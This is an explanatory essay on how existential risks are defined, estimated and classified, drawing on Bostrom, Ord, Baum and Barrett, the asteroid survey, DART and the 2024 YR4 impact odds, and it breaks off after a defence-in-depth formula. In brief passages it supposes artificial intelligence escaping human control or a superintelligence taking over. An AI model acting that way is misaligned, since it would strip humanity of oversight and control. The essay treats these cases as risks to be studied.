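# Assessing existential risks before reducing them: what a risk-assessment programme needs

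## What is an existential risk, and what does it mean to assess one?

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The usual candidates are asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), extreme climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. None of them has ever ended a civilisation like the present one, so there is no historical frequency to consult. Governments and charities still have to decide how much to spend on each. Risk assessment informs that decision by listing the risks, estimating how likely and severe each one is, and stating how good the evidence is.

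Scientists worried about humanity's end before the phrase "existential risk" existed. Physicists such as Szilard and Einstein spoke up about the atomic bomb, which their field had made possible, and others later raised concerns about environmental collapse, biological weapons and high-energy physics experiments. The phrase came from philosophy, when Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, treated these threats as a separate category. Research centres followed, and Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, date the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (now closed) to 2005, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2011 and the Future of Life Institute to 2014. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk. After filtering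 out most of the irrelevant ones, they counted about 10 published in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, though some of these discuss the subject only in passing.

### What counts as existential

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened this idea, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That can happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

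The United States Congress chose a narrower meaning. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". The Act uses a broader term, global catastrophic risk, for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Outside the statute, that term has no agreed lower limit. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposed floor of 10 million deaths and another of a tenth of the world's population, about eighty times as many.

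Suppose a nuclear war and the famine after it leave five million people alive, and their descendants rebuild cities and industry over the next two thousand years. Under every definition above, this is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Suppose instead that, after the same war and the same number of deaths, the survivors' descendants farm at subsistence level until the species dies out. The event is now existential under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, but still not under the American statute, because the war did not cause extinction.

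Suppose, for illustration, that such a war has a 5 per cent chance of happening this century, and that if it does, there is a 10 per cent chance the survivors never rebuild. The war then adds 5 percentage points to global catastrophic risk, 0.5 percentage points to existential risk in the philosophers' sense, and nothing to existential risk in the statutory sense.

Philosophers' concern with recovery goes back to a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's, which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes at length. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another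 billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. His ranking assumes that the remaining 1 per cent recover. If they never do, the 99 per cent war destroys most of the future that extinction would destroy.

The extinction-only definition is also harder to state than it looks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity is certain to die out some day, if only because the universe will eventually support no life, so the definition has to say "premature". It should also exclude the case in which *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species that flourishes. Even then, it omits a permanent worldwide tyranny, which could be about as bad as extinction. Its advantage is that people who disagree about much else can agree on whether anyone is left alive. A definition based on "potential" requires a view of which futures would be worth having, and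 ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Cremer and Kemp's objection that most people would not share Bostrom's view that a technologically transformed future is desirable. An assessor can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing separate figures for extinction and for permanent collapse, so that readers can add up the parts they care about.

There remains the awkward matter of when anyone could tell. On the day after the war nobody knows whether the five million will rebuild. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact costs humanity most of its future, the verdict has to wait for thousands of years. Greaves leans towards a definition by expected value, meaning the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In a first version, an event C qualifies if

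E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

where V is the value of the future, E(V | C) is its expected value given that C happens, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent and calls 50 per cent reasonable too. Leave aside the deaths and the lost centuries, and a war with a 10 per cent chance of permanent collapse destroys about a tenth of the expected value, so it does not qualify. With a 60 per cent chance it clears the lower bar and misses the higher one. The formula needs a further repair, because as it stands the mere discovery that a dictatorship is permanent could qualify as a catastrophe, when all the discovery does is bring news of one.

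### What a risk figure has to specify

Risk combines likelihood with severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A 1 per cent chance of 50 million deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million both give an expected toll of 500,000. If every risk on a list means extinction, severity is the same throughout and the ranking depends only on likelihood. But severity usually varies across published estimates. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 estimates across 13 kinds of hazard. Some were for extinction, some were for global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and some left severity open.

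Three figures in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review are easy to misread because they don't all cover the same period. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used how long the genus *Homo* has survived to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year. The chance of a collision with an asteroid more than a kilometre wide is about 1 in 120,000 per century, and Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe of every kind is 1 in 6 per century.

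Converting between them takes one line of arithmetic. If the chance of catastrophe is p in every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times. So the chance P of a catastrophe at some point in the century is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^100

An annual risk of p = 1 in 870,000 gives a risk of about 1 in 8,700 a century. Multiplying the annual risk by 100 is accurate enough for risks this small, but it overstates larger ones. A risk of 1 per cent a year comes to 63 per cent a century, not 100. The formula p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100) converts a century risk P back to an annual one, so Ord's 1 in 6 a century becomes roughly 1 in 549 a year. Over a century, Ord's total is about 1,450 times the ceiling for natural extinction. Comparing 1 in 870,000 a year directly with 1 in 6 a century would wrongly give 145,000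 times.

The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year. That is reasonable for asteroids but fits technology poorly, because a weapon can't kill anyone before it is built. The 1 in 549 figure is an average over a century that may include long periods of low risk and a few very dangerous years.

The same figures also differ in how severe an outcome must be to count. The 1 in 120,000 is the chance of an impact, and Ord thinks humanity might survive even a ten-kilometre asteroid. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the chance of extinction by a large asteroid.

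An estimate of existential risk also depends on what it assumes people will do to reduce the danger. Beard and colleagues interpret estimates against a "business as usual" baseline, in which people go on reducing risk about as much as they did when the assessor made the estimate. They suspect that this overstates most risks because it leaves out future technology and policy, though they add that economic growth can also make global systems more fragile. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already allows for a serious effort to reduce the risks, and would have been substantially higher otherwise. Either baseline is legitimate, but a reader who compares a business-as-usual figure with Ord's is comparing two different futures. An alarming estimate may also lead people to do more to reduce the risk, which would make the estimate too high.

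Finally, a figure may be the overall probability of an outcome or its probability if something else happens first. In the invented war above, the chance of permanent collapse is 10 per cent given a war and 0.5 per cent overall. Reporting the 10 per cent without the words "given a war" overstates the risk twentyfold. Assessors also use conditional figures to calculate overall ones. Hellman, for example, multiplied the probabilities of four successive steps, each conditional on the one before, to estimate the chance that a crisis like the Cuban one of 1962 would lead to nuclear war.

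### Two meanings of probability

Rougier and colleagues estimate that eruptions on the scale of Toba, the Indonesian supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. This kind of probability is a frequency, which researchers calculate by dividing the number of past events by the time the record covers. The range is wide, but it is clear what evidence would narrow it. Researchers can't calculate a frequency for human extinction, because it has never happened and no human would be left to count it if it did.

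The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a reasonable person should be given the evidence available now. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising that belief as new evidence comes in. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Similarly, before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so in one sense there was never any danger. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, because the people who had to decide did not yet know it was impossible.

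Most work on existential risk treats probabilities as degrees of belief, which raises the worry that anyone can write down any number. Beard and colleagues answer that assessors should give readers their reasons, which others can then criticise or improve on. This helps, but less than it would in most sciences, where there is so much data that the starting belief soon hardly matters. Data on existential risk are scarce, so two careful people who start with very different beliefs may continue to disagree.

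Because a risk estimate expresses a degree of belief, it can fall even when the danger itself has not changed. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* gives two reasons why the existential risk from climate change now looks lower than it did. Humanity has moved off the worst path for emissions, partly through its own efforts. Separately, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme outcomes less probable. The first change reduced the danger, while the second showed that it had been smaller than people feared. An agency that wants to know whether its spending worked needs to distinguish the two, and it cannot do so from a falling estimate alone.

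### The four tasks of an assessment

The 2022 statute lists examples of risks, including severe pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, but Sundaram and Mani find the criteria for choosing them unclear. Such a list also names only hazards, the things that could start a catastrophe. How much harm a hazard does depends on vulnerability, meaning the weaknesses of the society it hits. Jehn and colleagues describe growing criticism of early work in the field for studying hazards one at a time and neglecting the other factors that determine harm. For example, the natural-extinction estimate relies on humanity's long record of survival, which may make the present look safer than it is. Humans have survived every eruption so far, but for most of that time they did not depend on power grids and worldwide food trade. One hazard can also increase vulnerability to another. ÓhÉigeartaigh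 notes that after a nuclear war, the world might lack the resources to deflect an asteroid.

The next two tasks are to assess likelihood and severity, and assessors have to keep them separate. In the example of the five million survivors, the likelihood of the war stayed the same and only what happened to the survivors afterwards differed. An expert in deterrence has no special knowledge of what would happen to them.

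The fourth task is to judge the evidence behind each estimate, and it is the task most easily overlooked when the estimates are presented in a table. Some of these events are so rare that there are few records of them, some have no precedent, and some would result from several problems interacting. The asteroid figure of 1 in 120,000 is based on astronomers having tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre. Ord's figure for unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human ones, is 1 in 10, which makes up most of his total of 1 in 6. It is based on one well-informed person's judgement, and Ord asks readers to treat such numbers only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

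## Why would risks have to be assessed before they can be reduced?

A government that insisted on bringing every estimate up to the standard of the asteroid figure before paying for prevention might never pay for any. Still, "assess the risks before reducing them" sounds like common sense. Part of its appeal is that it runs together three claims of very different strength:

- Identification: nobody can reduce a risk that nobody has identified.
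- Comparison: nobody can choose well among risks without comparing their sizes.
- Adequacy: nobody should act against a risk until the evidence about it is good enough.

### Who holds which claim

Bostrom came close to making the identification claim in 2002. He complained that scholars had published more on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks, and argued that a sober look at what could go wrong was worthwhile because "we need to know where to focus our efforts". That phrase also suggests comparing risks, and the paper ranks the ways humanity might suddenly die out by rough probability, though only as a starting point for discussion. The paper does not support the adequacy claim. People learned to cope with earthquakes and epidemics by living through many of them, but trial and error is useless against something that can happen only once. Bostrom wrote that waiting for a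 visible demonstration of the danger is "decidedly not an option", since the demonstration might be the end of humanity.

In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends assessing some risks before acting on them, but not all. His recommendations for supervolcanoes are almost all assessment: finding every place where such an eruption has happened, improving the very rough estimates of how often they happen, and modelling the volcanic winters that would follow. For engineered pandemics he wants action straight away, including raising the Biological Weapons Convention's budget from $1.4 million to $80 million and screening all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens. For nuclear weapons he recommends both at once, with the United States taking its land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert while researchers work out how bad a nuclear winter would be. Ord seems to put assessment first mainly where nobody yet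 knows what a useful measure would look like. The commentary *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* notes that the list has nothing specific on several other dangers of human origin, such as nanotechnology and dystopias. We would expect that gap if the identification claim is right, because it is hard to recommend a measure against a catastrophe that nobody can describe in any detail.

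The most careful defender of the comparison claim is Seth Baum, who co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, with Anthony Barrett. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2019) says that some decisions need no numbers. Switching off the light on leaving a room reduces global warming very slightly, saves money and takes almost no effort, so nobody has to estimate the risk from warming before doing it. Numbers start to matter when a society divides a limited budget, or when a measure against one danger makes another worse. GCRI's own rule, set out in its *Risk & Decision Analysis*, is to quantify a risk only where there is a rigorous enough basis for doing so. This rule covers only the publishing of numbers, so it leaves open what to do in the meantime.

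Hardly anyone defends the adequacy claim outright. *Democratising Risk* comes closest, warning of "response risk", the danger that researchers on existential risk will recommend measures that do more harm than good. It proposes improving assessment by stating moral and factual assumptions openly, adopting newer methods from other fields, and letting more people take part in the judgement. The American statute of 2022 also puts assessment before planning, though as a matter of procedure.

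Even the claim that a risk must be identified before it can be reduced is not strictly true. Baum and Barrett (2018) point out in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war, a large asteroid and a large volcanic eruption could each block sunlight and ruin harvests. Stored food or alternative ways of growing it would help survivors of all three, and would help just as much if the sky went dark for a reason nobody had thought of. But people can't prevent a hazard they haven't identified, so the claim holds best for catastrophes that leave no survivors. Baum and Barrett consider only a small portion of the risks to be of that kind, but these include disasters in physics experiments and possibly a takeover by a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people.

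### The case for comparing before choosing

One reason to compare risks is that money spent on a small danger can't be spent on a large one. Ord's estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence is 12,000 times the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth this century. Even if both numbers were wrong by a factor of ten, in the directions that bring them closer together, the first would still be 120 times the second, so a very rough comparison is enough for this purpose.

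Size alone doesn't determine which risk an agency should spend money on. Baum and Barrett stress that a large risk may be expensive to reduce, or may hardly respond to anything people try. Suppose one risk is 10 per cent and another is 0.1 per cent, and a budget could remove either a thousandth of the larger or half of the smaller. Spending it on the larger risk would achieve a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the smaller. An agency that ranked the two only by size would choose the worse option. Assessment is therefore still necessary, but it has to cover more than size. Baum and Barrett ask which risks there are, how big they are, which actions reduce them, and by how much, and an agency can learn what its money buys only from the last two answers.

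Comparing risks is hardest to avoid when a measure against one risk increases another. Baum's first example is nuclear disarmament, which might make a major war less destructive but more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a major war this century is 10 per cent with nuclear weapons in place, and that such a war has a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation for good. The combined risk is 1 per cent. If disarmament cuts the chance that a war ends civilisation to 2 per cent, it reduces the combined risk as long as the chance of war stays below 50 per cent. Knowing that nuclear war is terrible isn't enough to tell whether disarmament would meet that condition. Nuclear power raises the same difficulty, since it displaces fossil fuels but can help more states to build bombs. So do restrictions on advanced AI, which might prevent a catastrophe but might also deprive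 humanity of help against other risks.

Many measures involve no such conflict. A food reserve helps after either a war or an eruption, and Baum and Barrett observe that the relative size of two risks matters less when one action reduces both. Their sizes still matter for deciding how large the reserve should be and what to give up for it. But there is much less need to quantify the risks than there is for disarmament, where an error in the numbers can lead to a dangerous policy instead of a good one.

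Another argument is that an agency needs a baseline to find out whether its work has made a difference. Estimates of total existential risk are too rough for this. If a programme removed a twentieth of the risk that Ord puts at 1 in 6, the change would be too small to detect. An agency can measure narrower things, such as the share of large asteroids that astronomers have found or the share of DNA orders that companies screen. Baselines for these are easy to establish and require no estimate of the chance of human extinction. But the agency still needs a reason to believe that these measures are related to the danger, and that reason has to come from some kind of assessment.

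Spending public money on reducing risks also has to be justified, and a finance ministry will want more than a list of frightening possibilities. Pointing to the size of the stakes isn't enough. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. If that is right, it justifies almost any project that helps at all, so it cannot help a ministry choose between two of them. Some measures, though, can be justified by their more ordinary benefits. Bostrom thought that better disease surveillance and stocks of medicines would probably be cost-effective even for someone who ignored existential risk. Baum recommends looking for such overlaps, partly because most institutions that manage risk have a mandate for smaller and likelier disasters and never asked for an analysis of the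 end of civilisation. Such analysis does occasionally influence decision-makers who didn't ask for it. Baum and Barrett note that Mikhail Gorbachev credited research on nuclear winter with influencing his decisions on nuclear weapons.

The comparison claim therefore holds for large budgets and for measures with dangerous side effects, but it is mostly false for cheap measures that do good anyway.

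The adequacy claim is harder to defend, because for many of these risks conclusive evidence would arrive together with the catastrophe. But part of it still holds, because the amount of evidence needed seems to depend on how much harm the measure itself could do. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom argues that a coalition of states might have to attack a country that refused to control self-replicating nanotechnology, even if that country had attacked nobody. If the assessment behind that decision were mistaken, the coalition would have started a war over nothing, which is a clear example of response risk. A mistaken assessment behind a telescope survey would only waste some telescope time, so it seems reasonable to demand much better evidence for the attack than for the survey.

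### How a catalogue lowered the risk from asteroids

According to Baum, scientific study of the asteroid threat goes back to the 1940s. By 2002 the outline of the hazard was clear, but astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially dangerous objects. That year Bostrom reported an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. He thought a body would probably have to be at least that large, and more likely 3 to 10 kilometres across, to end human life. The one that struck the Yucatán peninsula in the age of the dinosaurs was 10 to 15 kilometres wide.

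NASA had already set itself a target. In 1998 it adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across. It got there a few years late. Nobody moved an asteroid in the process, and yet the estimated risk fell steeply. One impact in 500,000 years is a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Before the survey, that chance was spread over all the large asteroids, seen and unseen. Each time astronomers found one and calculated that its orbit would miss the Earth, they could strike its share from the total. If f is the fraction they have found and cleared, what remains is

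remaining risk = (1 − f) × original risk

With 95 per cent of the asteroids found, the remaining risk is a twentieth of 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 100,000 per century, close to the published figure of 1 in 120,000. The formula assumes that undiscovered asteroids are about as likely to hit as catalogued ones. It also leaves out comets from the outer solar system, for which Ord asks for separate research.

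The survey did not by itself make the world safer by a factor of twenty, because looking for asteroids doesn't change the chance that one is on course to hit. A perfect survey about to begin would have 4,999 chances in 5,000 of giving the all-clear for the century and one chance in 5,000 of finding such an asteroid. Averaged over the two outcomes, the risk is still 1 in 5,000. The survey makes people safer only in the bad outcome, since somebody might be able to push aside an asteroid found decades ahead. The catalogue is therefore unusual in being both an assessment and the first half of a defence.

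The one-kilometre cutoff turned out to be questionable. In a detailed study that Baum and Barrett describe, Reinhardt and colleagues took account of an asteroid's speed, angle and density as well as its width. They defined a cataclysm as an impact that releases at least 200 megatons of energy. Energy is a poor measure of human harm, and Baum and Barrett say that nobody really knows what a 200-megaton impact would do to civilisation. But on this definition, Reinhardt and colleagues found that an asteroid only 300 metres wide could cause a cataclysm, and that most of the risk came from objects between 300 metres and a kilometre, which a survey with a one-kilometre cutoff would ignore. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. By that deadline, NASA had found fewer than half of them. It is now building NEO Surveyor, which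 it describes as the first space telescope designed for planetary defence, to look for dark asteroids and comets that reflect little visible light.

NASA first tested deflection, the other half of the defence, in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid 170 metres wide that circles a larger one called Didymos. Mission leaders had aimed to shorten its nearly twelve-hour orbit by 73 seconds, according to Science News Explores' *NASA's DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids' orbit around the sun*. The impact shortened it by 33 minutes. NASA reports that debris flying off the surface acted like rocket exhaust and roughly doubled the push. The pair's joint orbit around the Sun also changed, by 0.15 seconds in 770 days.

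That second change is tiny, and it shows why the catalogue has to come first. The Earth travels the length of its own radius in about three and a half minutes, so if an asteroid were heading for the centre of the Earth, a change of 0.15 seconds per orbit would take some 1,400 orbits, or 3,000 years, to make it miss. Didymos is about 800 metres wide and much heavier than its moon, so a single small spacecraft can change its orbit only slightly. Smaller asteroids are easier to move, and for any size an early push is far more effective than a late one.

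Europe's Hera probe has since gone to inspect the damage to the asteroid Dimorphos. In November 2026 Astronomy Now's *NASA's spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA's Hera reveals* reported an enormous crater, and ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* describes one whole side of Dimorphos as flattened. A survey of the sky could not have shown how such an asteroid responds to an impact. Baum and Barrett's question about how much an action achieves, one of the four they pose, could be answered only after somebody took the action.

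### The odds of 2024 YR4

The warning system got its first real test two years after DART. In late 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile picked up an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The odds passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, as Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) recounts. The odds rose to 3.1 per cent, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*, before further observations ruled out an impact in 2032. At about 60 metres across, the asteroid could have wrecked a city, though it was never an existential risk. Astronomers would use the same method to assess an asteroid large enough to be one.

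A chance of hitting the Moon remained, and then the asteroid faded from view. Ground-based telescopes last saw it in March 2025 and would not have seen it again until 2028. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to find it on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was about 25 times fainter than anything a telescope on the ground could detect. They publish enough detail for a reader to recalculate the odds. Picture a ruler laid across the asteroid's path near the Earth and Moon. Before February the best estimate was that it would cross the ruler at −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of the spread of likely error) of 23,000 kilometres. To hit the Moon it had to cross between −260,500 and −257,870. If the errors follow a bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of the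 curve lying below x standard deviations from its centre, the chance of a hit is

Φ(11,130 ÷ 23,000) − Φ(8,500 ÷ 23,000) = Φ(0.484) − Φ(0.370) ≈ 0.042

or about 4.2 per cent, close to the 4.3 per cent that NASA had published. The new images moved the best estimate to −280,610 and cut the standard deviation to 720 kilometres. The nearest edge of the Moon's window is now 28 standard deviations away, so the chance is zero for any practical purpose.

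The same calculation shows why impact odds often rise before they fall sharply. If the original uncertainty is halved and the best estimate stays the same, the chance of hitting the Moon rises to about 6 per cent, because the Moon fills a larger share of a smaller range. If the uncertainty is cut to a tenth of its original size, the chance drops to around 0.01 per cent. The odds for the Earth tripled in early 2025 for the same reason, and NASA attributed the later all-clear for the Moon to improved precision, not to any shift in the orbit. The latest study, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), puts the asteroid's width at 61 metres and confirms that it cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

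If asteroid 2024 YR4 had been on course for the Earth, astronomers would have had eight years' notice. Planetary defence experts considered that too short to prepare a deflection mission, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. An accurate assessment would have told people where and when to evacuate, but perhaps not much more. Such cases will probably become more common. De Wit and colleagues expect new telescopes to find many more asteroids tens of metres across. These soon become too faint to follow from the ground, so astronomers could discover them faster than they can make the observations needed to tell whether each one is dangerous.

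### What the other risks lack

Asteroids suit this treatment because Newton's laws describe their motion almost completely. Three teams separately measured the position of 2024 YR4 and got nearly identical answers. No theory predicts a president's decisions in a nuclear crisis with comparable accuracy. Supervolcanoes are physical objects too, but geologists can't use a few photographs to calculate when one will erupt, and no equivalent of DART exists for volcanoes.

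Astronomers can also estimate how many large asteroids there are, so they know roughly how many they have yet to find, and each one they rule out as a threat lowers the remaining risk by a known amount. By contrast, a laboratory that shows one virus to be harmless learns very little about the viruses somebody might design next year. Baum and Barrett place a takeover by superintelligent AI at the opposite end of the scale from asteroids. When they wrote, no such system existed, experts disagreed about whether and when one would, and the history of computing was only a limited guide. Developers can also change a system's design while assessors are still studying it.

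Publishing the orbit of a dangerous asteroid helps everyone who wants to deflect it without increasing the threat, but a published list of the most dangerous ways to alter a pathogen might help someone who wants to cause harm. Even planetary defence could involve an adversary, because a government able to steer asteroids away from the Earth might be able to steer one towards an enemy. Ord suggests restricting deflection research to methods that nobody could turn into weapons, and Baum has analysed the trade-offs in using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids.

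Finally, taking time to study asteroids carried little risk. The chance of an impact by a kilometre-wide body during a ten-year survey was about 1 in 50,000. If Ord's 1 in 10 risk from artificial intelligence were spread evenly over a century, which it probably isn't, the risk during ten years of study would be about 1 in 100, or some 500 times as great.

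## How are the kinds of existential risk classified, and can the list be complete?

An agency responsible for existential risk as a whole first has to decide what to look for, whereas astronomers who survey the sky for asteroids already know. A list of hazards by name doesn't help much, because one name can cover very different dangers. A pandemic, for example, could start with a virus that jumps from animals to people, escapes from a laboratory or is released on purpose. Researchers have proposed several finer classifications, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats* that the best classification depends partly on its purpose.

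A single example makes the differences easiest to see. Suppose a small group releases an engineered virus. Travellers carry it to every continent before anyone notices, most people die, and the survivors live in scattered groups without electricity or medicine.

### Outcomes and origins

In 2002, Bostrom classified existential risks by their outcome. In a "bang", humanity dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops into the far more capable civilisation that Bostrom calls posthuman. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation arises, but in a form that achieves very little of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses what made it valuable.

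In 2013 Bostrom replaced these with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The dividing line became "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level possible. The new categories make slow endings easier to classify. If the survivors of the virus farm at subsistence level for ten thousand years and then die out, that is extinction before maturity. The old categories fit this case poorly, because the disaster is hardly sudden, yet human life ends, whereas in a crunch it continues. If the survivors' descendants live on without ever rebuilding, that is permanent stagnation.

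Classifying risks by outcome draws attention to ways of improving the survivors' chances. Bostrom suggests that a good record of today's technology would make recovery easier, while exhausted deposits of coal, oil and minerals would make it harder. Outcomes are much less useful for sorting hazards, because the same hazard can end in several ways. Bostrom's 2002 paper, for example, lists badly designed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids forcing a choice by describing separately whether people survive, whether civilisation keeps its capacities, and whether humans still have meaningful agency.

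Classifying risks by origin, usually as natural, accidental or deliberate, instead draws attention to how a catastrophe begins. The remedies for a deliberate release of a pathogen are to keep dangerous knowledge and materials away from people who would misuse them, and to counter the extremism that motivates such people. Neither would do much to prevent accidents. Bostrom recalls Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally made one that killed all the mice it infected. Stricter laboratory rules might prevent such an accident, but they wouldn't stop a natural virus, for which the obvious measure is to monitor disease in animals.

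### What breaks, and why nobody stops it

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) describe each scenario by what goes wrong between its origin and its outcome: which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or contain it. A system is critical if disrupting it beyond some limit would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. These systems range from the organs of the body to the food supply and public utilities.

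In the example, the virus attacks the body, and then hospitals and power stations fail as their staff fall ill. It spreads because it copies itself and because airlines carry it. The human failures could include individuals misjudging a danger, institutions lacking staff or having the wrong incentives, and weak international monitoring. Avin and colleagues give the example of Fukushima, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. For the virus, this scheme draws attention to the spread, and so to limiting human contact and planning how a society would function while people kept apart.

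The scheme is useful for finding measures that work against several hazards, such as food production that doesn't need sunlight. But Avin and colleagues say that relevance to many risks doesn't by itself make a measure a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probabilities of the risks also matter.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 article, are more interested in why a society is fragile in the first place. They borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

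risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and putting the houses in an earthquake zone is exposure. Liu and colleagues then divide vulnerability and exposure by cause. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from failing to act, acting carelessly, or making a deliberate choice. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the American government paid billions to rebuild New Orleans although it knew the city would remain unsafe.

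The vulnerabilities in the virus example include public distrust of the authorities, and the exposures include dense air travel. Building trust takes years, so it has to begin long before an outbreak. Governments may also neglect this work once they have a technical fix. Liu and colleagues worry that a simple recommendation, such as more capacity to make vaccines, could let politicians feel they had dealt with the problem.

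Nobody could calculate with the formula, because vulnerability and exposure have no units. The categories also overlap. Artificial intelligence appears in the article as a hazard, an intentional vulnerability and an indirect exposure. The scheme is more useful for prompting questions about a society than for sorting risks into separate categories.

### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) classify risks by the points at which people could have stopped the catastrophe. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. Each risk gets one label for each layer it has to break through.

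| Layer that fails | Class | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Natural | Nobody causes it |
| | Unseen | A few people cause harm they did not foresee |
| | Accident | A few people cause harm they foresaw but did not intend |
| | Malicious | A few people intend the harm |
| | Latent | Many people cause harm they did not foresee |
| | Commons | Many people foresee the harm and carry on |
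| | Conflict | Many people intend the harm, as in war |
| Response | Large | The damage is already global when people can first react |
| | Leverage | One or a few steps multiply the damage enormously |
| | Cascading | The damage grows through many moderate steps |
| Resilience | Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere people could live |
| | Vector | People carry it with them |
| | Agency | Somebody sets out to reach every survivor |
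| | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people |
| | Capability | Society loses an ability it needs to survive |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic started by terrorists as malicious, cascading and vector. "Cascading" means there is time to respond, and early action is worth far more than late action. If cases double every four days, starting the response twelve days late means eight times as many cases. "Vector" means that people who avoid infection will survive, which is an argument for isolated refuges. Beckstead has objected that extra refuges might add little, because submarine crews and isolated peoples already exist.

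How a risk is classified depends on details that the hazard's name leaves out. A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm and ends in a fatal nuclear winter is an accident that spreads by leverage and destroys the habitat. If a conventional war escalates and the survivors never regain the technology to withstand some later disaster, it is a conflict that removes a capability. A better warning system would help against the first but might not help at all against the second. Origin also matters for the law, because the prospect of blame discourages recklessness. But as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, the prospect of blame also gives people a motive to conceal an accident while there is still time to contain it.

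The layers lead to a simple piece of arithmetic. If c is the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction, the overall chance of extinction is

p = c × g × e

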